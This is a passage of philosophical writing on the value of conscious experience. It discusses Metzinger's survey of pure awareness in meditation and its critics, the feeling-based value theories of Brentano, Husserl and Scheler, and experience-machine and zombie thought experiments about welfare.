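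Each participant chose one experience in which pure awareness had stood out or which they remembered especially clearly. They then answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. *The Elephant and the Blind* (Metzinger, 2024), a book about the survey and the accompanying written reports, reproduces the researchers' chart of the scores, with the questions listed from highest rated to lowest.

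| Question about the experience | Place among the 92 |
|---|---|
| Did you feel at ease? | 1 |
| Did you feel at peace? | 2 |
| Did you feel relaxed? | 5 |
| Did it have a quality of "blissfulness"? | 17 |
| Did you have emotions? | 63 |
| Was there a sense of self? | 68 |
| Did you have thoughts? | 70 |
| Did you have any desires? | 87 |
| Was there pain? | 91 |

Gamma and Metzinger then sorted the questions by which answers rose and fell together, and settled on twelve groups, or factors. They named the two strongest "Time, Effort and Desire" and "Peace, Bliss and Silence". Four more describe the awareness itself as knowing itself, wide awake in the present moment, bright or radiant, and empty of any self. Another four cover thoughts and emotions, perceptions of the body and its surroundings, control over one's mind, and a feeling like touching the world and being touched by it. One factor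 concerns pure awareness during sleep and dreams. The last, "Witness Consciousness", takes its name from Advaita, where the witness is the awareness to which everything appears and which can never become an object itself.

The twelve factors explain 44% of the variation in the answers. Different statistical tests gave anywhere from four to fourteen factors, and the researchers chose twelve partly to keep apart aspects of the experience that seemed distinct to them. The model fitted the data poorly when they required each question to belong to only one factor. The list is therefore a first attempt, and another team might divide the experience differently.

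People who reported more time, effort and desire tended to report less peace, bliss and silence, with a correlation of −0.40. A tranquilist would expect this, but the correlation does not establish whether the absence of craving caused the peace or resulted from it. The survey also asked only about desires in general, so someone who wanted the bliss to last could have answered yes, although Gloor would not call that a craving.

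### How a state without feeling can be blissful

Gamma and Metzinger suspect that pure awareness is the simplest form of consciousness, which they call minimal phenomenal experience. Their working hypothesis is that it involves no sense of time, place or self, and no perceptions, thoughts or feelings. Yet their participants rated peace and bliss among the highest, and most people would call those feelings.

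The survey allowed participants to report experiences in which they were aware of other things besides awareness itself. The researchers treat pure awareness as a prototype without sharp boundaries, so some experiences are more typical examples than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Someone who became aware of awareness itself while enjoying a garden could describe that experience, and her answers would include her enjoyment.

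Metzinger adds that pure awareness is not itself an emotional state but can trigger joy, gratitude, love and awe. Some written reports fit this. Several people describe weeping, typically as an intense episode was ending, and one says that tears came, thinking began and the experience faded. In such cases, the feelings may arise as people leave the state. Metzinger leaves to future research the question of whether people have these feelings during pure awareness or only before and after it. The questionnaire cannot settle this, because participants rated each quality only once for the whole episode.

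He also defines peace as the absence of conflict within experience, such as between competing desires. A state could be peaceful in this sense without any feeling. One participant felt "like a contented stone", and another noticed "no need to be happy or unhappy". This definition explains the ratings for peace better than those for bliss, because other participants described tears of joy or a stream of love flooding the body.

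Some scholars of mysticism have held that such experiences contain nothing, not even bliss, and so must be exactly alike for everyone. Woods, Windt and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States*, a study of 252 people in Australia who practised Shamatha (a Tibetan Buddhist method), Thai Forest breath meditation or Stillness Meditation (a secular technique that an Australian doctor developed in the 1960s). The participants rated 48 aspects of their deepest experience of stillness, usually within a week of a retreat or class, so they relied less on distant memories than Metzinger's participants did.

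In all three groups, people typically reported few thoughts or perceptions, great calm and a highly positive experience. But the groups differed clearly in how much bliss or joy they reported, and in how awake and absorbed they felt. So these meditators do not all seem to reach a single state whose nature is bliss. An Advaitin could say that few of them had recognised brahman, or that people cannot rate its bliss from 1 to 7, though if they cannot, high ratings for bliss would not support Advaita either.

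### What the ratings can say about value

Most participants in the 2021 survey already cared a great deal about meditation, rating its importance to them at a median of 90 out of 100. The researchers could not use more than 60% of the submitted responses because too many questions were unanswered. Gamma and Metzinger also suspect that some people chose their most impressive experience over a more typical one, and that religious or philosophical teachings influenced the answers. High ratings in the survey therefore reveal little about typical experiences of pure awareness, and nothing about whether such experiences are worth more than other goods, such as friendship.

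A random sample would remove the bias but would still only show how the experience felt. A hedonist could treat the ratings as direct evidence of value, leaving aside general doubts about how well people observe their own minds. Aquinas would ask what the meditators had come to know. One of them felt that they could see reality correctly for the first time, realised that there was "nothing left to do", and could not help crying afterwards at having lived under constant pressure to change something. On a tranquilist view, those few seconds were as good as any experience could be, even if the sense of seeing reality correctly was an illusion.

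Metzinger warns against trusting that sense, because someone can feel that she has found her true nature or the essence of consciousness without having found it. This is sensible advice for a scientist, but it sets aside why Advaitins valued the state so highly. They believed it revealed a person's real identity with brahman, and someone who felt that identity when it did not exist would still be mistaken.

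He finds a closer precedent in the Greek sceptics. According to Sextus Empiricus, they hoped to gain peace of mind by working out which appearances were true. When they failed, they stopped judging, and peace of mind followed by chance, as a shadow follows a body. Epicurus's ataraxia came from having few needs, but the sceptics reached theirs by giving up beliefs, including beliefs about what is good by nature. They found rest by no longer insisting on an answer, though Aquinas held that the mind can rest only when it has one.

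### A culture of consciousness

Metzinger thinks that pure awareness could become the core of what he calls a *Bewusstseinskultur*, or culture of consciousness. Such a culture would treat people's states of mind as worth caring for and developing, and would rely on ethics and scientific evidence in doing so. *The Quality of Consciousness*, Clark's review of the book, describes the task as identifying which conscious states are valuable in themselves and helping people to reach them, while protecting each person's control over their own mind. Metzinger's suggestions include secular meditation lessons in schools, safe use of psychedelic drugs, and devices that let people monitor their own brain activity. He also asks what a good conscious death might involve.

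He values control over one's own mind because he thinks we have so little of it. He borrows a comparison from the eleventh-century Tibetan teacher Milarepa, who likened most people's attention to a dog that chases every stick, and a meditator's to a lion that turns to face whoever threw it. Companies now profit from capturing attention through social media and other technologies. A culture of consciousness would try to teach people to notice this and choose for themselves.

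Clark gives three reasons for cultivating pure awareness: it usually feels good, it can give people a sense of belonging to a larger reality, and it may reflect a truth about us. Metzinger thinks science finds no lasting self inside a person, so an experience without a self would be closer to the facts than ordinary experience. On this third reason, as on Aquinas's, a state is valuable because of what it gets right. But by Metzinger's own standards, the experience cannot establish that there is no self. Someone who already accepts this on scientific grounds may value the experience as a way to appreciate it more fully, much as someone who knows the depth of the Grand Canyon gains something by seeing it.

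In an earlier book, *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), Metzinger proposed three conditions for a desirable state of consciousness. Such a state should minimise suffering in all beings that can suffer, offer some insight, and lead to behaviour that makes further valuable states more likely. None of these conditions requires pleasure. He also warns that meditation is mainly about insight and that some of its discoveries are unpleasant, such as how often the mind wanders involuntarily. A hedonist would recommend such a discovery only if it made people happier later.

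Metzinger's question also differs from a maximiser's. If a school had a spare hour each week, a maximiser would ask which use of it would produce the greatest total of good experience, while Metzinger would ask which states the pupils would do well to be able to enter, and whether they remain free to refuse. Similarly, it can be worth teaching every child to swim even if it isn't better for them to swim as much as possible. When Clark writes of maximising our conscious potential, he means widening the range of experiences open to people. This does not require adding up their experiences or creating more people to have them.

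Metzinger's view and classical utilitarianism differ most over creating new kinds of minds. Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium on creating artificial sentience, because machines might suffer without anyone realising it. A classical utilitarian could support this as a precaution, but would have to stop supporting it once happy machines could be built reliably and cheaply enough. Metzinger's idea of a culture of consciousness implies no duty to build them.

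The proposal leaves open how to choose when insight, comfort and autonomy conflict. Metzinger is not a moral realist, so he does not think there are objective facts about the value of experiences that could settle the matter. Research can show what a state is like and what it leads to, but members of the culture would still have to decide together how much insight, comfort and autonomy each matter to them. Another society could decide differently without making a mistake.

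### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Metzinger calls pure awareness in meditation the best and most natural candidate for the simplest kind of experience. In *Is Meditation the Royal Road that Leads to Pure Consciousness?*, Losoncz (2025) objects that Metzinger's survey assumed this. Metzinger sent the first invitations to committed meditators, one question was whether they had been aware of meditating, and 63% of the final sample answered in German, his own language. In *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026) also examine what they call the meditation thesis, which they regard as the basis of Metzinger's approach.

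Participants could answer that they had not been meditating, so the questionnaire did not force the result. But its sample cannot show that meditation is a better route to pure awareness than others. Losoncz suggests that psychedelics may be faster, and points to people who report pure awareness arriving unprompted in daily life. Metzinger attributes these reports to earlier practice, which he says has prepared unconscious processes in people's brains and made them better at recognising such moments. This may be true of experienced meditators, but he also says that many people have had similar moments in childhood, or without ever having practised, which supports Losoncz. Metzinger does not limit his cultural proposal to meditation. According to ICPR's conference page *Thomas Metzinger* (2024), he planned to use psychedelics as his main example in a talk about it.

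Losoncz's historical argument is more relevant to value. Medieval Christian writers used "meditation" for sustained reasoning about a subject, often scripture, and "contemplation" for the state in which God lifts the mind above itself. Modern Burmese reformers did much to shape the vipassanā that many participants practise, simplifying it for laypeople and giving less weight to renunciation and moral rules. Early Buddhist mindfulness included telling wholesome states from unwholesome ones, so it differed from observing everything without judgement. Modern meditators may therefore be cultivating one part of what older traditions valued as a whole. The survey could not detect what is missing, because none of its 92 questions is about how people lived afterwards.

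Schöllhorn-Gaar (2026), in *Pure Consciousness and Bewusstseinskultur*, doubts that an experience without positive perceptual content can be the foundation of a culture, and concludes that this is a lasting challenge for Metzinger. The doubt is understandable because a culture has to decide what to teach and what to forbid, and an experience in which nothing appears doesn't seem to favour any answer. Metzinger could say that the experience is only a starting point and that guidance comes from ethics and evidence. But then a culture might follow the same ethics and evidence without giving pure awareness any special place.

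Viertbauer (2026), in *On Perception and Pure Consciousness*, questions Metzinger's contrast between spirituality and religion, and argues that Metzinger devalues religion by treating it as a carrier of unscientific ideas about the self. Metzinger (2026), in *Replik*, answers Viertbauer, Schöllhorn-Gaar, Lang and four other critics to explain more fully what he means by minimal phenomenal experience.

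The dispute over religion is partly the old dispute about the object of contemplation. A Christian participant in the survey described expanding awareness as God's love touching them and kindling their own love for God and all creatures. Metzinger can record this as a report of love and awareness without deciding whether God was there, but for the participant that question may be essential. Metzinger answers that affirming what one does not really know is a form of dishonesty towards oneself, and he includes claims about what is ultimately real among the things people affirm in this way.

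## Value as something feeling discloses: Brentano, Husserl and Scheler

The Christian in Metzinger's survey felt love for God, and describing only how warm or strong that love was would leave out whom it was for. Franz Brentano, his student Edmund Husserl, and Max Scheler, who met Husserl in 1901 and joined his movement, built theories of value on the view that love, admiration and grief are about something and can be right or wrong about its worth.

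Suppose that Joan has died and her friend Ruth is grieving. Ruth sleeps badly, feels a weight in her chest, and keeps reaching for the phone to call Joan. A hedonist counts the grief as bad because it is unpleasant, and would see no reason for Ruth to refuse a pill that ended it without side effects. Scheler can call the grief a fitting response to the loss of someone of great worth, and say that if Ruth felt nothing, she would be failing to take in what had happened.

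### Feelings that are about something

In philosophy, "intentionality" means that a mental state is directed at an object, not that someone is acting on purpose. Brentano (1902), in *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, treats intentionality as the common feature of everything mental, so that there is "no hearing without the heard" and "no joy without the enjoyed". The object need not exist, since a child can be afraid of a monster under the bed.

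Pure awareness may be an exception to Brentano's claim that every mental state is directed at something, though a follower of his could answer that it is directed at itself. Grief is an easier case, because Ruth's grief is about Joan even if the weight in her chest isn't about anything.

Scheler distinguished a state of feeling, such as an ache, from the act of feeling something. An ache is distinct from how a person takes it, since one patient may bear a toothache calmly while another resents it. In his 1913 book on sympathy, he describes two parents standing beside the body of their child. They feel one sorrow together because they are grieving over the same loss, but they could not share a toothache in this way.

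A feeling can be about something and still be mistaken, as when someone dreads a harmless spider. To reach a theory of value, we need the further claim that some feelings show us what their objects are worth.

### Brentano on correct love

In 1889 Brentano lectured to the Vienna Law Society on whether any moral truths hold regardless of what a church or state commands. He began by sorting mental acts into three classes. In the first, a person simply has something in mind, such as a golden mountain. In the second, she makes a judgement, accepting or rejecting what she has in mind, as when she believes that there is a God. In the third, she has an emotion for or against it. Brentano calls these emotions love and hate, but he uses the words broadly enough to cover mild liking, hope, sorrow and acts of will.

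Brentano thinks that when one person loves what another hates, one of them is right, just as when two people make opposite judgements. Merely thinking of something, such as a golden mountain, is neither right nor wrong. He calls a thing true if it is right to accept it, and good if it is right to love it. One thing is better than another if it is right to prefer it. He does not mean that better things deserve more intense love, because people would then have to hold back their joy in one good thing to save their strength for a better one.

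People love things that do not deserve it. A miser starts by wanting money for what it buys and ends up sacrificing himself for the money itself. Brentano returns to judgement to distinguish correct love from the miser's. Many beliefs are blind, such as childhood prejudices, even though people may hold them without doubt. Others are self-evident, such as a person's belief that she is now hearing a sound, and it would be ridiculous to ask for her reason.

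Brentano finds the same difference among pleasures. Liking sweet things is an impulse, and if another species preferred bitter ones, we would call it a matter of taste. But if a species loved error for its own sake and hated insight, he says we would call that love absurd, because we experience our own love of insight as right.

Olson explains in *Brentano's Metaethics* that a person is supposed to notice this rightness by comparing their attitude with the opposite one and finding that theirs has something the other lacks. Ruth could compare her grief with an imagined gladness that Joan is dead. If Brentano is correct, she will experience the grief as right and the gladness as wrong, much as she would see the difference between accepting and denying that two and one make three.

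G. E. Moore admired the lecture, but in a 1903 review that shares the book's title, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, he objected that nobody could get the idea of good merely from the experience of loving. They would also have to perceive that their love was right. The theory then depends on this perception, and it is fair to ask whether it exists. Olson says that Brentano's theory sheds light on value if we have inner access to the correctness of emotions that does not depend on what we already think valuable, and he calls this a "very big 'if'". Ruth, for example, may find gladness at the death repellent only because she already believes that Joan mattered.

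Sinhababu's case for hedonism also relies on introspection, which he thinks supports only the goodness of pleasure. Brentano thinks it supports more, and counts insight, correct feeling and even having ideas as good in themselves, along with joy. They cannot both be right about what introspection shows, so each has a reason to be less sure of his own report.

On Brentano's view, a single experience can be good in one respect and bad in another. Olson gives the example of a sadist's pleasure, which is good as pleasure but bad as pleasure in something bad. By the same reasoning, Ruth's grief is bad as pain but good as a correct response to Joan's death. Brentano can therefore agree with the hedonist that the pain counts against the grief, but unlike the hedonist he can say that its correctness counts in its favour.

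### Husserl on perceiving value

For Brentano, Ruth loves Joan, and goodness enters only when she judges that this love is correct. She does not perceive goodness in Joan. Husserl, who lectured on ethics at Göttingen before the First World War, compared feeling much more closely with perception. He used the word *Wertnehmung* for the feeling in which a person takes in the value of a thing, to match *Wahrnehmung*, the German word for perception.

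For Husserl, feeling discloses value in layers. Ruth must first be aware of Joan, and of the news that she has died. Her feeling builds on that awareness and presents Joan as precious and her death as a loss. Feeling can also confirm what was only a thought before. Someone who hears that there is a blue jug in the next room has an "empty" thought of it, and seeing the jug fulfils the thought. A new colleague who learns at the funeral that Joan was kind may believe it in this empty way, but Ruth remembers the nights when Joan sat up with her and feels how much that kindness was worth. *Axiological and practical reason in Husserl* focuses its account of his value theory on such fulfilment and the truth that belongs to it.

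If feeling resembles perception, further experience should be able to correct it. It often does correct grief, though it could not show that a headache was a mistake. Ruth might find letters in which Joan had mocked her for years, and conclude that she had misjudged her friend. Or she might learn that the hospital had confused two patients and Joan was alive, so she had nothing to grieve about.

These cases show that grief depends on beliefs. A sceptic can say that Ruth's beliefs already contain everything she knows about the loss, and that her feeling is only a reaction to them. Husserl would answer that someone who knew every fact about Joan and felt nothing would not fully grasp why her death was a loss, just as someone who had only read about a painting would not yet have seen its beauty. This is a plausible description of how people come to appreciate things, but it assumes there is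 a value for the unfeeling person to miss.

### Scheler's ranking of values

Scheler went further, holding that a thing has value for us before we perceive or know it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Max Scheler*, 2011). For instance, people walking into a room may find it welcoming before they can say what is in it. He thought that we "see" the beauty of a painting as we see its colours, though with the heart, and that we feel a positive value as something that ought to exist.

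For Scheler, love is a movement towards the deeper value of a person or thing, so Ruth's love let her notice a patience in Joan that others took for slowness. He also held that each person has a unique way of loving and of giving things meaning, and that when someone dies, that way of loving is lost, and a world with it. This explains why another friend, just as amusing and helpful, would not make up for losing Joan. A hedonist can accept that Ruth would go on missing her, but on the hedonist's view, if the new friendship gave as much pleasure, Ruth's life would have lost nothing of value.

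In *Formalism in Ethics* (two parts, 1913 and 1916), Scheler arranged values in four ranks. They are listed here from lowest to highest, with invented examples from the friendship.

| Rank | What can have such value | In Ruth's friendship with Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Food, warmth, comfort | Long lunches in the sun |
| Vital | Health, vigour | The hill walks that kept them both strong |
| Spiritual | Beauty, justice, knowledge | The music Joan taught Ruth to hear |
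| Holy | Whatever is revered as absolute, such as the divine | The prayers they said together |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five ranks of value, with usefulness above the pleasant, though Scheler was inconsistent about where usefulness belonged. He deliberately left good and evil out of the ranking. Drozdek (2013) explains in *Scheler* that they arise when someone makes another value real. For example, if Ruth cooks for Joan when Joan is ill, Ruth is serving Joan's health, and the moral goodness lies in her doing so.

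Scheler says that we feel the order whenever we prefer one value to another. He also gives five signs that one value is higher than another:

1. **It endures.** The comfort of a bath is over when the bath is. It would be odd to tell someone "I love you for the time being", because love presents itself as lasting, even if it later fails.
2. **It need not be divided.** Two people who share a loaf get half each, but both can have the whole of a song.
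3. **Other values rest on it.** A coat is useful because warmth is pleasant, and warmth is pleasant only to a living body, so the vital supports the pleasant.
4. **It satisfies more deeply.** This differs from intensity. Scheler thought that people who are discontented at heart chase one strong pleasure after another, while those who are content can enjoy small ones.
5. **It depends less on a particular kind of creature.** Sweetness has value only for beings with a sense of taste, whereas truth could matter to beings with quite different senses.

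The second sign works well for the comparison between bread and music, and it gives a reason against treating all value as a stock to be shared out. The other signs are less secure. A hedonist can accept that some satisfactions are deeper and call them better pleasures. The first sign relies on love seeming lasting to the person who feels it, but infatuation seems lasting too.

The encyclopedia illustrates the order with a sacrifice, not eating too much ice cream for the sake of health. This example is no better, since a hedonist would do the same to avoid feeling ill. Ruth's case is harder for a hedonist to explain. She went without sleep to sit with Joan in Joan's last week, although Joan was unconscious and Ruth got no pleasure from it. Ruth acted as though something mattered more than comfort or health, but her doing so doesn't prove that anything does.

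Nicolai Hartmann, a German philosopher who developed Scheler's theory, evaluates five tests for ranking values in *Ethics Volume Second Moral Values* and distinguishes a value's strength from its height. Lower values are often stronger, meaning that violating them is worse. It is worse to let a neighbour starve than to leave him without music, even if music is the higher good. With this correction, ranking values by height no longer implies that a town should build a concert hall before it feeds its people.

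### A future with nothing to respond to

The bliss of hedonium, as Pearce describes it, would not be about anything. Brentano might doubt that this is possible, since he thinks joy is always joy in something. The minds in such a future would have no insight and nobody to love, and could at most enjoy their own sensations. Their joy would still be good on his account, but it would resemble the liking for sweet things, an impulse that nobody experiences as right.

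For Scheler the loss is greater, because he ranks the pleasant lowest among values and the future would contain little else. Nobody in it would be a person in his sense, with their own way of loving, so nobody's death would be worth grieving.

A hedonist can reply that a fitting response is needed only where there is something to respond to. Nobody in a world of hedonium would be failing to grieve, because nobody would have died. This is a fair point about grief, since close friends in a village where no one had yet died would not be missing anything by never having mourned. But the villagers have each other to love, unlike minds made of hedonium. Scheler can add that positive values ought to exist, so an absence of friendship and beauty counts against a future even if no one there could notice it, though someone who denies this will find nothing wrong with the bliss.

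The theory is also a weaker defence of suffering than it may seem. Ruth could respond to Joan's worth with gratitude, which feels good. A mind redesigned as Pearce proposes might respond to the death with a drop to a milder pleasure and still understand what it had lost. Scheler can reply that gratitude responds to Joan's having lived, while grief responds to her being dead, and that a cheerful response to her being dead would be false. But his account doesn't settle how much grief has to hurt. His case against the pill is therefore much weaker if it would only let Ruth sleep than if it would make her indifferent to Joan.

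### When feelings disagree

Brentano admits that one person loves what another hates. Scheler explains such conflicts by arguing that people and cultures differ over which things have a given value, while the order of the values stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cow, which has one value for a Hindu and another for a rancher. But on Scheler's view, neither of them could be right to prefer vital values to holy ones.

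This explains some disagreements about grief well. One family wails at the graveside and another stands in silence, and both may be honouring the dead. It does not help when people dispute the order itself. An atheist may think that nothing is holy and health matters more than any ritual. Scheler would call this a kind of blindness. He argued in an essay on resentment that people who cannot attain a value may come to belittle it. No doubt some do, but the atheist can say that believers overrate the holy because they fear death, and neither explanation shows who is mistaken.

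People who disagree about the colour of a jug can look at it in daylight, but values have no equivalent test. Drozdek considers it a fairly serious weakness in Scheler's account that values are open to emotional intuition but closed to reason. Brentano and Husserl avoid this weakness to some extent, because they allow reason to check feelings against each other. For example, if a woman values her friend's recovery but resents the only treatment that can bring it about, her attitudes are inconsistent, whatever recovery is worth. Such checks can reveal inconsistency, and new facts can reveal errors like Ruth's about the letters, but two consistent and well-informed people could still rank knowledge and comfort differently.

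Another reason for caution is that Scheler's order, with the holy at the top and bodily pleasure at the bottom, is close to what a European Christian of his time would have expected to find. His own judgments also changed. In 1915, between the two parts of *Formalism in Ethics*, he published *The Genius of War and the German War*, which praised the war. He later lectured against the rise of fascism and distanced himself from the Catholic Church. So his feeling for values badly misled him at least once, at about the time he was using it to work out their eternal order.

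A view can have a local origin and still be true. Brentano points out that Pythagoras's theorem holds for every thinking being although nobody is born knowing it, and he accepts that there were long periods without any moral knowledge. But anyone can follow a proof of the theorem, whereas Scheler can only ask readers to feel the order of values for themselves, and many who try do not find it.

The hedonist's simpler objection is that only the feeling is certain. Ruth may be wrong about Joan but not about being in pain. Brentano agrees that we know our own present experiences with certainty, but the experience Ruth knows in this way is grief for Joan. Calling it an ache that happens to have been caused by a death describes it less accurately, and phenomenologists have good reason to insist on this. Their practice of careful description later gave rise to interview methods for studying experience.

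Neither side can settle what is valuable by appealing to Ruth's certainty. As Carlsmith argued against Rawlette, a person can be certain how a feeling feels and still be unsure that it is good or bad. Similarly, Ruth can be certain that her grief presents Joan as precious and still wonder whether Joan was. Garfield's reading of Buddhist ethics, on which training helps people see their situation more truly, depends on a similar assumption that there is something to see.

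### The best among attainable goods

Scheler and Brentano both thought that love reveals what is valuable. Scheler rejected utilitarianism, but Brentano held that we should choose the best among the ends we can attain. He said that this good includes the family, the state, all present life and "even distant future times", and that an equal good deserves equal love wherever it occurs. Olson accordingly ascribes to him the view that we ought always to bring about the best available outcome.

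Brentano supports this with a principle of addition. An hour of joy is better than a moment of the same joy, and two similar goods together are better than either alone. Anyone who denies that duration matters, as he thinks Epicurus did, must say that an hour of torture is no worse than a moment of it, and that a life of joy with one moment of pain is no better than a life of pain with one moment of joy.

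Brentano uses addition to argue against the idea that some goods are beyond comparison. He rejects as absurd the claim that a single act of noble love is worth more than all scientific insight together, because each act of insight has some finite worth, and enough of them must eventually exceed any finite amount. The argument also threatens Scheler's ranking, since if enough pleasant afternoons can outweigh one great artwork, a higher value does not always outweigh a lower one. But Brentano assumes without argument that values of different ranks lie on one scale. Scheler could reply that they do not, so adding afternoons never brings us any nearer to the worth of the artwork.

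Even so, Brentano cannot carry out the hedonist's calculation. He knows of no way to compare an act of insight with an act of love, and he thinks pleasures are hardly easier to measure. He ridicules the idea that someone could report getting 127 times, or perhaps 1,077 times, as much pleasure from a Beethoven symphony as from a good cigar. He advises developing all our best abilities together, because knowledge without love, or love without knowledge, does little for the common good. This is a reason to keep both knowledge and love while they serve the common good, but it would not tell a planner how much of either to give up for a vast amount of bliss.

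Husserl took over the rule that we should always do the best that is attainable, and made it the highest law of his early ethics. Under this rule, an act that would be good by itself is the wrong choice when a better one is possible. *Husserl's Appropriation of the Categorical Imperative* describes this law as the high point of his attempt to build a formal ethics on the model of logic. The rule specifies how to choose without specifying what is good, just as logic specifies which conclusions follow regardless of what the premises are about. A hedonist can therefore adopt the rule, insert pleasure as the only good, and arrive at hedonium. Husserl would object to treating pleasure as the only good but could accept the maximising.

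Husserl soon revised this view. Moritz Geiger, another phenomenologist, objected that it would be ridiculous to ask a mother to work out whether looking after her child was the best thing she could do. Husserl came to think that love can place demands on a person that no greater good cancels. Chu García, in *Do Scheler's Objections to Kant also affect Husserl's Ethics?*, finds that Husserl and Scheler disagreed over whether ethics should consist of imperatives, but that both gave a decisive role to the individual person. Scheler thought that a person may be called to do something that nobody else is called to do.

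During Joan's last week, Ruth could have spent her nights answering calls on a crisis line, where she might have done more good. On Husserl's early rule, she should have gone to the crisis line if that was the best she could do after counting the friendship among the goods at stake. On his later view, and on Scheler's, she could recognise that the callers mattered as much as Joan and still be right to stay with her.

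## Whether value depends on consciousness, on pleasure or on neither

Scheler would say that Ruth's friendship with Joan was worth more than anything Ruth felt in it, and a hedonist would deny this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick tested such disagreements with a thought experiment called the experience machine. A user floats in a tank with electrodes in her brain, which give her whatever experiences she chose beforehand. She believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experience mattered, everyone should want to plug in for life. Nozick thought we would refuse, and concluded that we care about something besides how our lives feel from the inside.

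Uriah Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, describes a version of the experience machine in which you give up very little except contact with reality. The machine reproduces the experiences you would have had anyway, except that a strawberry that would have disappointed you at seventy tastes amazing. An unfeeling double takes your place at home, so nobody misses you. A hedonist has to accept the offer because the strawberry adds some pleasure, but Kriegel reports that most people would rather stay out.

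### Surveys on the experience machine

People who refuse the experience machine may only want to keep the lives they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could stay or return to their real lives. He told some students nothing about those lives, others that they were prisoners, and others that they were rich artists.

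| Real life outside the machine | Would stay | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 46% | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared only about keeping the life they knew, nearly all should have stayed, and if they cared mainly about living in reality, most should have left for Monaco. The even split suggests that both motives influenced their choices. The prisoners' answers show only that people will give up reality to avoid a miserable life, which a pluralist can accept.

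Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84% of participants refused the machine in a scenario close to Nozick's. He also tried to remove participants' bias towards their present lives by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine and nearly all his worst from reality. Boris must now choose one permanently, and 55% of participants thought the machine would be better for him.

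Dislike of tanks and electrodes also seems to affect whether people would accept an experience machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, found that 29% of people would accept the machine, but 53% would accept a pill with similar effects.

The share who choose reality falls from 84% to about half when their present life no longer counts in favour of reality. Bias may therefore explain a large part of the refusals, though these studies differ in too many ways to measure its effect exactly. Bias does not explain why 45% thought Boris would be better off in reality, because he has no single familiar life to protect and almost everything he has enjoyed happened in the machine. Some participants may have doubted that the machine would work, but others probably rejected hedonism.

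Kriegel has another case, in which nobody has a present life to protect. God offers you one of two lives after death, and you will not remember choosing. You can be Shakespeare, writing one astonishing play after another, or Sisyphus, grinning as you push a rock up an endless hill. Both lives feel equally fulfilling. A hedonist should be indifferent between them, and should prefer Sisyphus if his life includes one extra second of pleasure. Few people would be indifferent. A hedonist may suspect that they are still imagining Shakespeare's life as more enjoyable, but she needs evidence for this, because the story rules out that difference.

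### Why a zombie's life seems to have no value for it

The experience machine keeps the experiences and takes away the real achievements and friends. Philosophers also imagine the opposite case, a zombie that behaves just as a human being does and whose inner workings do the same jobs, but which has no subjective experience.

Suppose God tells you that in twenty-four hours you will permanently become a zombie, with no conscious experience. In compensation, your zombie self will live for 900 years, grow very rich and write a book that transforms philosophy. Kriegel expects that you would feel cheated if you were thinking only of your own good. Now suppose the devil threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with a perfect replica unless you do him a favour today. You would have no reason to spend your last conscious hours preventing this. So it seems that a zombie's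 life can't be good or bad for the zombie.

Kriegel wrote his paper for *The Importance of Being Conscious*, a collection edited by Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz for Oxford University Press. He compares five explanations of this intuition, and hedonism is the simplest. If only pleasant and unpleasant experience affects welfare, nothing can make a zombie better or worse off. But suppose God foresees that the rest of your life will contain slightly more displeasure than pleasure, with no torture and a fair amount of joy, and offers to turn you into a zombie at once. Hedonism implies that you should accept, because zero welfare is better than slightly negative welfare, but Kriegel would decline.

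The second explanation is that experiences can benefit us without being pleasant. Seeing a panda or suddenly solving a problem might be good for someone even if it gave her no pleasure. This would explain why a mildly unpleasant life is worth keeping. But if every year of such neutral experience adds a little value, enough years will outweigh any finite amount of bliss. If, for illustration, a year of bliss is worth 100 units and a year of neutral experience is worth 1, an immortal who feels no pleasure will surpass 900 years of bliss after 90,000 years. Kriegel would choose the bliss without hesitation. He could avoid the conclusion by saying that later years add less and less value, but the immortal never gets bored, so it is hard to see why they should.

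Both explanations also imply that Shakespeare and Sisyphus are equally well off, so Kriegel looks for a view on which consciousness is necessary but real achievements still count. One candidate comes from G. E. Moore, who held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose Shakespeare's enjoyment of writing a play is worth 10 units to him and the play by itself is worth nothing to him. The two together might be worth 18. A salesman who enjoys writing spam emails just as much gets only 10. Kriegel finds this mysterious, because the extra 8 units must be due to the play, the only difference between the two cases, yet on Moore's view the play itself is still worth nothing to Shakespeare.

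He prefers the fourth explanation, on which the play comes to be worth 8 units to Shakespeare once he experiences it in the right way. Experience unlocks the play's potential to be valuable for someone, a potential the spam lacks. A zombie who wrote the same play would gain nothing, because it could not experience the play.

Gwen Bradford objects that views of this kind give no reason why experience should be essential. Great plays and real friendships, unlike spam, must have some feature that makes them good for the people who have them. If so, it is unclear why they would not also be good for a zombie who had them. She therefore asks for a rationale for limiting welfare to conscious beings, and Kriegel accepts that he has not fully provided one.

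Bradford also told Kriegel that she would much rather become a zombie that would finish all her projects than die. He replies that she cares about the projects being finished, and that it would be just as good if a colleague or a benevolent God completed them. This is convincing for a book that anyone could finish. But if Bradford says she cares about finishing it herself, Kriegel has to insist that the zombie's work would not be part of her life in the sense that matters for welfare, which is the claim she disputes.

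### Whether consciousness makes a being a welfare subject

The fifth explanation is that a zombie is not the kind of thing that can have welfare. Lee defends this view, holding that to be a welfare subject is simply to be conscious, or at least capable of consciousness.

One advantage of this explanation is that it distinguishes a zombie from a person whose joys and sorrows exactly cancel out. The person's life has zero value to her, whereas the zombie's life has no value to it, not even zero, just as the number three has no temperature. The other explanations seem to treat the two alike, since the total is zero in both cases.

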